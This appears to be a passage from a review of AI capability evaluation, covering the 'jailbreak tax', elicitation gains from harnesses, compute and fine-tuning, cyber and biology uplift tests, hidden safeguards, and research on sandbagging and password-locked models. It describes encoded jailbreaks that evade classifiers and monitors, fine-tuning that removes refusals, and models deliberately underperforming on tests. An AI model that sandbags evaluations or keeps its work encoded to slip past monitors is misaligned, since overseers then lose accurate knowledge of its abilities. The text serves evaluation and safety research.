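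The multiple-choice format makes the loss of ability look smaller. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing alone scores about 25%. Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its total score on WMDP Bio, or 47% of the part above guessing. In Zhu and colleagues' worked example, the jailbreak disguises the question but leaves the answer options in plain text. A model that hasn't understood the question can still look for the most plausible option, but this doesn't help an attacker who needs a full set of instructions. The questions were also harmless, so the jailbreaks had no refusals to overcome. Zhu and colleagues assume that losses on harmful questions would be similar.

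The average tax across the 28 jailbreaks overstates the tax for a skilled attacker. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and an attacker would choose one that does. The strongest jailbreak got 92–100% of 25 harmful prompts past a biology classifier, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy at maximum thinking by only 2%. Versions of this jailbreak that were better at evading the classifier didn't reduce accuracy further, so a developer can't count on stronger classifiers to force attackers to use jailbreaks that make the model less accurate.

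### Longer tasks

An attacker may want the model to carry out a project instead of answering a question. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this with 30 open-ended biology tasks, in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 could search the web, use tools and delegate work to other agents. Its average score was 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced the score by an average of 40.0%, to about 35%. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

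Five of the nine jailbreaks encode the request. When Zhu and colleagues applied these unchanged, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain text, which a monitor could read and block. They therefore instructed the agent to keep its work encoded throughout, but the average share of turns that stayed encoded ranged from only 27.5% to 76.5% across these jailbreaks.

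The 40% figure could therefore be too low or too high. An attack that stayed hidden throughout might reduce ability more, because here the agent did much of its work in plain text. A skilled attacker might lose less, because the researchers had made only a first attempt to adapt the jailbreaks to long tasks. The jailbreak that barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions reduced it much more here. Zhu and colleagues think part of the jailbreak's text distracted the agent from its instructions, which an attacker could probably fix.

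### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found that, for most attacks, the jailbreak tax was about the same for the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. But Zhu and colleagues found that it fell steeply as Claude models became more capable. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

The models in the two studies barely overlap in ability. On the WMDP biology questions, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the 2025 study, had a baseline of 82.8%. Haiku 4.5, the weakest in the 2026 study, had 82.2%, though the prompts differed. Both findings could be right if the tax starts to fall only above that level. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the tax didn't fall as the Llama baselines rose by 13 points from the smallest model to the largest. Yet the average tax fell from 33% for Haiku 4.5 to 24% for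 Sonnet 4, whose WMDP baseline was only three points higher. WMDP scores are therefore a poor measure of whatever reduces the tax in the stronger Claude models.

The choice of attacks is a better explanation. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study, 19 encode the text, and a model that can decode it recovers the whole question. In a check of transcripts from three Claude models, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode some text that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The attacks that reduced accuracy most in the 2025 study had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the prompt. If the rewriting drops a number or makes it vague, even a model that makes no math errors can't get the right answer. Nikolić and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to leave the question unchanged, but it may not always have done so. Neither study ran the rewording attacks on the newer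 Claude models, which would test this explanation directly.

The two studies also calculate accuracy differently. Zhu and colleagues divide by all the questions, so a question the model declines or fails to answer under a jailbreak counts as lost ability. Nikolić and colleagues leave such questions out. If weaker Claude models more often gave no answer, some of the improvement in the 2026 study would disappear under the 2025 formula, and the tax on the strongest models would be even lower than reported.

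Prompting probably accounts for a smaller part of the disagreement. Haiku 4.5 most often did best with a direct request for the answer, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode the text first. Choosing the best of ten prompts may therefore have helped the stronger models more. But fixing the prompt would lower the jailbroken scores by only several points in most cases, which is too little to explain a fall in the tax from 33% to 8%.

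For current frontier models, the 2026 result is a better guide than the 2025 one, at least for attacks that leave the question intact. It covers only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic ran the study, but the company relies heavily on safeguards and had little to gain from finding that jailbroken models keep their abilities. The 2025 result is still a good reason not to assume that every bypass preserves most of a model's ability, because a bad enough rewording can ruin even a very large model's answers.

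### What a safety argument can assume

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues recommend that it not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. For questions that a frontier model can answer in one reply, a sensible default is to assume that a jailbroken model loses no capability. Under the best attack they tested, Opus 4.6 performed within 2% of its level without a jailbreak, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

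The average jailbreak tax is the wrong figure to use because attackers can choose among bypasses. When Souly and colleagues took the best of their jailbreaks for each request, the average StrongREJECT score was at least 0.95 on all three models they tested, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the best single method. Attackers must be able to recognize the best answer to choose it, so a high tax probably hinders novices more than experts.

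A developer that has measured the jailbreak tax for a particular bypass, model and task can reasonably use it to help estimate what someone who used that bypass is likely to have obtained. The figure is a poor guide to other bypasses, and the developer should measure it again when the model changes. Jailbreaks may really reduce ability on long tasks, but the evidence is too preliminary for a developer to lower its hazard estimate by 40%.

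Even if jailbreaks reliably reduce a model's ability, the reduction is reassuring only if the remaining ability is too low for the harmful task. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on average through the 28 jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. If Sonnet 4.5's ability at some task were already dangerous, the reduction in Opus 4.6's ability would offer no protection.

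## Measuring how far prompting, tools, compute and fine-tuning raise results

Bypassing a model's safeguards may reduce its ability, but the user can often recover that ability with a better setup, and may get stronger results than any the developer measured. The elicitation gain is the rise in score from a plain setup to a stronger one. It is a sound measure of the stronger setup's effect only if the model, tasks and safeguards stayed the same between the two runs, and if the evaluator didn't choose that setup because it happened to do well on the tasks used for the final score.

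### Running the comparison

Both runs have to use the same checkpoint of the same model, served by the same company. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one may let the model read less text at a time or store its weights less precisely.

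Under the guidance, evaluators should also record whether safeguards were on, and the methods and effects of any jailbreak attempts. But the guidance includes rewording prompts to reduce refusals among the ordinary ways to find a model's upper limit, which mixes bypass with elicitation. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 35 of the other 70 right. With a new prompt, it refuses only 10 and gets 45 of the other 90 right. The score rises from 35 to 45, but both times the model gets half of the questions it attempts right. So the new prompt reduced refusals and probably didn't improve skill. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model or harmless tasks, or at least detect it by recording the refusal rate for every prompt.

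The evaluator keeps the model and safeguards fixed and changes one thing at a time, first the prompt, then the tools, then the number of attempts. It is worth then testing the best settings together, since their effects can overlap or reinforce one another. Under AISI's protocol, researchers start with a baseline and a pilot study, and are asked to report failed experiments as well as successful ones. The failures are useful evidence because a score that doesn't change after thirty serious attempts to raise it is more likely to be near the model's limit than a score nobody tried to raise.

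Evaluators can read the transcripts of failed runs to work out what to try next. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, separates "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. For example, an agent fails spuriously if it finds the flaw in a program but submits its answer in the wrong format. A better instruction should fix that, and the evaluator should correct the problem before drawing any conclusion about the agent's ability.

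All this trial and error creates a risk of overestimating the gain. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt would solve 40% of such tasks in the long run. Chance alone moves each score by about seven points in either direction. If the results were independent, the best of the 20 prompts would score about 53% on average, and the evaluator would report a gain of 13 points that doesn't exist. (The error is usually smaller in practice, because a set of easy tasks raises every prompt's score at once.)

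The remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and score on another. The International Network recommends setting aside two to five tasks for exploring by hand, about 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, with this last set kept unseen until tuning is over. It calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. However, the split leaves only about 25 tasks for the final score in a benchmark of 100, and a score near 50% on 25 tasks has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Evaluators need more tasks than that to detect small gains.

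Evaluators should also report the tokens, attempts, money, training data and staff time used to reach each score. Staff time is easy to forget, but many attackers couldn't match three weeks of a skilled person's work on improving a scaffold.

### Prompting and the compute-equivalent gain

Ten-point gains on a mathematics test and a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a model's training compute would have had to increase to get the same improvement.

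The calculation has four steps. First, measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute $C$. Second, measure its score with the improvement. Third, estimate $C'$, the amount of training compute that would produce the higher score without the improvement. Fourth, divide:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often couldn't estimate $C'$ directly from published results, so they looked for cases where a small model with the improvement beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20.

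The review covers two methods that use prompting alone. Asking a model to work through a problem step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but made each answer about ten times as expensive. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, and smaller gains elsewhere.

Most of the improvements in the review raised results as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. AISI's statement that elicitation can match five to twenty times the training compute probably comes from these figures. Many of them are lower bounds, so 20 isn't the maximum. A large gain on one test also doesn't imply a general gain. Training a model on examples of people following instructions, and then on human preferences, matched more than 3,900 times the training compute at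 following instructions but gave no gain on many other language tests.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI and other developers train their current models to reason before they answer, so a plain setup in 2026 already includes much of what the step-by-step prompt achieved in 2023. Allowing for a further ninefold gain from that prompt on top of a current model's score would count the same improvement twice.

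### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score reflects how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both results on the same day. The games contain nothing for a model to refuse, so no safeguard was involved.

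ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting. The 62.7% came from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from the "high" setting one or two steps below it. Comparing the harnesses at equal effort gives the gain from the harness alone:

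| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Switching from the Standard harness to the stronger one raised scores by 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort setting. Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum raised them by 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only about 2 in the stronger one, where scores were already close to 100%. At maximum effort, the run also cost less in the stronger harness, at $17,332 compared with $26,098.

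OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

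People soon compared scores across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged there that it had made the same comparison. Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. That is still a very large improvement over 7.8%, but the other 37 points of the apparent lead come mostly from the harness.

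ARC Prize now reports both scores because they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant for estimating what malicious users could do with a released model, since OpenAI offers these settings to its ordinary API customers.

### What XBOW's test of GPT-5 can show

A hacking claim from August 2025 is harder to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported that the model was about as good as the older o3 at capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text, and that GPT-5 couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, soon announced much better results. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that its agent passed 79%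 of an internal benchmark with GPT-5, compared with 55% using a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In a short run against real systems, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets as before.

De Moor and Ziegler kept their agent the same and changed the model, so the 24-point rise on their benchmark is the gain from switching to GPT-5. They conclude that their platform unlocked abilities that weren't apparent when OpenAI tested GPT-5 in isolation, but measuring the gain from the agent would require GPT-5's score on the same tasks without the agent, which they don't give. OpenAI's scores can't be used instead, because OpenAI tested different tasks and compared GPT-5 with a different older model.

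De Moor and Ziegler mention that o3 had been of little use in their system, although OpenAI's tests rated it about level with GPT-5. This hints that the agent mattered, since two models that tie in a plain setup may be far apart in a demanding one. For example, GPT-5 could write long, correct sequences of commands, an ability that is more useful to an agent that spends hours exploring a system. But they give no score for o3, so this evidence is only suggestive.

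If a vendor's agent breaks into a real system during a test and someone confirms it, that is good evidence that the model and agent together can do it. The test is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed or how much the model contributes. XBOW's security experts had built special tools for the agent, split the work among specialised agents and added a coordinator to direct them. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and XBOW has a product to sell. The successes also needed careful checking, because XBOW's own checking software sometimes accepted invalid findings for one class of vulnerability.

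XBOW's result is consistent with the system card, which described OpenAI's scores as probable lower bounds because better scaffolding could raise them. The result suggests that this caveat deserved more attention than readers would naturally give it. Early access lets outside companies test a model sooner, but it doesn't show how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. XBOW had GPT-5.5 before its release and again ran the model inside its own agent (XBOW, 2026).

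A co-founder of the security company Armadin says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through a combination of extra training and human expertise. If so, those benchmarks can no longer measure further gains. But the claim doesn't establish how much the training and the expertise each contributed, or what either would have achieved alone.

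### Trying again

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to repeat the attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A test with one attempt per task would therefore greatly understate what someone could achieve with the model by trying 20 times.

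Applying the formula to an average score can give the wrong result. A model that has a 5% chance of solving each task and a model that always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the others both score 5% on a single attempt. After 20 attempts at each task, the first will have solved about 64% of the tasks, and the second still only 5%. Most models are somewhere in between, so evaluators should repeat each task and count how many the model solves at least once.

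Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy when an attack on a computer either gets into the system or doesn't. It's much harder when one of 20 different laboratory protocols works, because a novice can't tell which by reading them and would have to try them in the lab. For such tasks, the 64% is only the chance that at least one of the answers is good.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit repeated answers to the same problem. In one condition the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model repairs software and can run the code to check its work,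 the gains were much closer, at 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

Even the gains without feedback are somewhat inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On a medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that a second language model could pick out the right answer often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks, so having to recognize the right answer is less of a barrier than it used to be.

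### Token budgets in cyber tests

Repeated short attempts can't replace one long attempt when a task has many dependent steps. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still making progress as it approached the token limit.

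AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the tested models finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks, and might have concluded that none of the models was capable of one.

AISI found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Because the weights had changed, the rise from 3 to 6 is not an elicitation gain, even though both versions had the same name. With only ten attempts each, the rise could also be chance. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before. Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply to poorly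 defended systems.

The pattern also holds for shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size costs more. But runs with a 50-million-token limit were cheap, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, a task that the model completes once in 20 tries would cost about $200 per success.

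The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI measures a cyber task's length by the time a skilled person would need, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The tokens needed rise with the human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for risk. AISI has tested this relationship only on hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend.

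### Where more compute stops helping

The benefit of a larger budget depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
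| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their typical budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Both findings can be right, because most of the improvement comes below the budget at which McFadyen and colleagues started measuring. An elicitation gain is therefore hard to interpret unless both the starting and final budgets are reported.

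On HealthBench, by contrast, the typical token budget is tiny, and multiplying it by more than 600 made almost no difference. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If that's right, a budget large enough for a biology questionnaire may be far too small for a hacking test. A flat curve may also mean the scaffold is too weak to use the extra tokens.

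A large compute budget can go toward one long session or several fresh starts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings like those in chess. If one batch has ten times as many independent attempts as another, its best attempt beats the other's best ten times out of eleven, a gap of 400 Elo points. Within a single session, several agents initially improved faster than this because they could build on their earlier work, but all of them improved more slowly at the largest budgets. Someone with a lot of compute may therefore get better results by restarting the agent several times, as long as each session is long enough to finish the task and they can identify the best result.

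### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They did this to find out what a determined attacker could turn the models into.

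The researchers separated two kinds of training. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0%. With some adjustment, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The second aimed to increase the model's skill. For biology, the researchers trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find.

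On a set of open-ended questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused, human experts scored about 20%, and the fully trained model scored higher than the experts. Much of the difference between the two models comes from removing refusals, so the elicitation gain is the difference between the refusal-free version and the fully trained one. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

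The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The score on those rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, neither the original nor the trained model completed any of the simulated network attacks. Browsing hardly helped. The trained model didn't browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful in only 4%. Choosing the best of several next steps, or training on successful attempts by a stronger model, added no more than four points.

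Wallace and colleagues also estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

Most of the remaining failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so it isn't surprising that a little more training in one field didn't fix these problems. A model with less agent training might gain much more.

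The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

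That conclusion is reasonable for the methods tested, but other methods could raise results further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple, which matters given what XBOW reported the same month with a specialised agent. Fine-tuning can also fall short for what Redwood Research calls boring reasons. The model may need more examples than the tester has, or it may do better with strategies that human demonstrations wouldn't teach it.

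### Revealing skill or adding it

Some improvements clearly reveal skill the model already had. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved when OpenAI stopped the harness from deleting the model's reasoning, a change that taught it nothing about the games. Other improvements add skill to the system without changing the model. A web browser supplies facts that may not be in the weights, and XBOW's agent contains its builders' expertise.

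The main clues to whether fine-tuning drew out a latent skill are how little data the gain took and whether it carries over to quite different tasks. OpenAI's biology training combined browsing, expert datasets and refusal removal in a single run, so evaluators can't tell from the final scores how much of the skill was latent. They can find out more by saving checkpoints and training separate versions that each leave out one of these components.

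For estimating danger, though, the money, expertise and time an attacker needs matter more than whether the skill came from the weights or the scaffold, because a working exploit is equally useful to the attacker either way. Changing two settings takes a few minutes, and a 50-million-token attempt costs tens of dollars at most, while OpenAI's fine-tuning required a specialised team and a large computing budget. A latent skill that only such a team can bring out may therefore be less of a threat than a skill added by a free download.

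Who can get these results can also change quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now write and run attack scripts on demand, and that chatbots can help people install it if they find that daunting. Once somebody packages a scaffold that took experts months to build, the next user needs almost none of their skill. RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress in breaking into a system, which saved time and money. A test that starts every model from scratch would miss that gain.

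Whether a method reveals a skill the model already has or adds a new one still matters for predicting future performance, because a latent skill may surface as soon as someone finds the right prompt or setting. That is one reason developers leave a safety margin for later gains.

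## Telling refusal, hidden underperformance and inability apart

A high score shows that a model can do a task at least that well, but a low score is harder to interpret because something may have kept the model from doing better. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat this as a basic limit of AI evaluations, which can put a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A low score has five possible causes, and several may affect the same test.

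| Cause | What the tester sees | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The model declines, or a notice reports a block or a switch to another model | Counting refusals apart from wrong answers |
| Hidden safeguard | Willing but weak answers on topics the developer restricts | Harmless tasks of equal difficulty, or a repeat test with the safeguard off |
| Sandbagging | Willing answers with believable mistakes | Fine-tuning on a few correct answers, after which the score jumps |
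| Weak elicitation | Formatting errors, missing tools, unfinished runs | A bigger budget or a better setup, which raises the score |
| Inability | The same low score on harmless tasks, at larger budgets and after fine-tuning | No single test; it is what remains after the other four |

A hidden safeguard and sandbagging can produce identical answers. The developer can switch off the safeguard for a test, but there may be no way to switch off sandbagging.

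### Five checks, from cheapest to most demanding

Reading the transcripts takes little effort and catches most refusals, misformatted answers and runs that hit a token limit. Sometimes the model also mentions holding back in its written reasoning. Anthropic had an earlier model, Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5, and a researcher reviewed the nine that it scored as even slightly suspicious. In eight of them, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 was reluctant to do harmful tasks, but it planned to hold back in only two of those. In the ninth, the model decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved its result. This is mildly reassuring, but the method works best when a model writes down what it is doing.

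Next, the tester counts refusals separately from wrong answers. Software can do much of this counting for Fable 5, because Anthropic's API returns a reason and a category for each request that the new classifiers block.

Suppose a model succeeds at only 30% of the dangerous tasks it attempts. To find out why, the tester can give it harmless tasks that need the same skills. If it succeeds at 60% of those, the likely explanations are a hidden safeguard, sandbagging on the dangerous topic, or harmless tasks that are too easy. Human experts can help rule out the last explanation by attempting both sets. If the model succeeds at only 30% of the harmless tasks too, a safeguard limited to the dangerous topic probably isn't the cause, but the model could still be sandbagging on everything.

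Giving a model better tools and more attempts tests whether weak elicitation caused its low score. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. A score that doesn't rise is less informative, because a model that makes deliberate mistakes may gain nothing from better tools.

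Fine-tuning comes last because it requires correct answers to train on and either the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. A large jump in performance after training on one or a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability.

### The hidden limit on Fable 5

For a short time in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a safeguard that could have defeated most of these checks. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing hardware or software for very large training runs. Anthropic wrote in the launch version of the system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

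Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests, but less effectively, whereas requests flagged by the other new classifiers would go to Opus 4.8. The methods, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters.

Suppose an outside researcher had asked Fable 5 that week to plan a training run for a large language model. The model might have complied with a tidy but mediocre answer, with no refusal or safeguard notice in the transcript. Asking again would have produced more weakened answers, and the researcher couldn't have fine-tuned the model without its weights. The researcher would reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 was poor at this kind of work, even if the model did it well without the safeguard.

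The researcher might have exposed the safeguard by also asking about a harmless task that needs much of the same engineering, such as training a large weather model. But a classifier can also flag the harmless request. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered one of Fable 5's visible downgrades that week.

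Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its effect on testing could still have been large, because a benchmark of AI development tasks could trigger the safeguard on nearly every question.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping those most willing to break it. These reasons explain why Anthropic restricted the requests, but not why it hid the restriction. One likely advantage of hiding it is that determined users can't easily see which requests are blocked and reword them.

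The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, who called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Some critics also worried that academics would not be able to benchmark the model or do public-interest AI research.

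Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". This largely resolves the benchmarking problem, since testers can now see which answers to exclude. It doesn't address Howard's objection, and Willison still wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Mowshowitz considers the restriction legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake. That distinction is right, at least for testing, because testers lose some answers to a visible restriction but have to doubt every low score in the area if the restriction is hidden. Outside testers now have good reason to ask a developer, before they begin, whether any of its safeguards are invisible.

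### Abilities locked behind a password

To learn which methods can uncover a hidden ability, researchers need a model that they know has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). The models learned to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password, and could check their results against the model's score with it.

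For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often recovered hidden ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. But when the training answers came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed well below its full ability, however many answers it was trained on.

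Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers. This method needs no worked examples. It recovered most of the ability on the coding tasks but did much worse on mathematics, because the model that the locked model imitated was so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Most of these models had about 7 billion parameters. A simple password is also easier to undo than some other ways of hiding an ability. In a toy experiment, models trained with the password lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning.

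In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues added a stronger lock called circuit breaking, which changes both the model's answers and its internal activity when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in the 2025 study, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

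Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it is answering. Le and colleagues suspected that the earlier attempt had used the wrong kind of change. They compared the activations of a model answering honestly with those of the same model underperforming. The difference gave them a direction $v$, and they set each activation $h$ to its honest value $t^*$ along it:

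$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v$$

The usual method adds a fixed amount in that direction. Here, the second term removes the current value and the third adds the honest one. In one small model, the value was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the new value was about 60% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, so adding too small an amount would have left accuracy low.

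The new method recovered 94–101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. In two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 94% and 99%, but it recovered only 44% in a third and failed on circuit-broken models.

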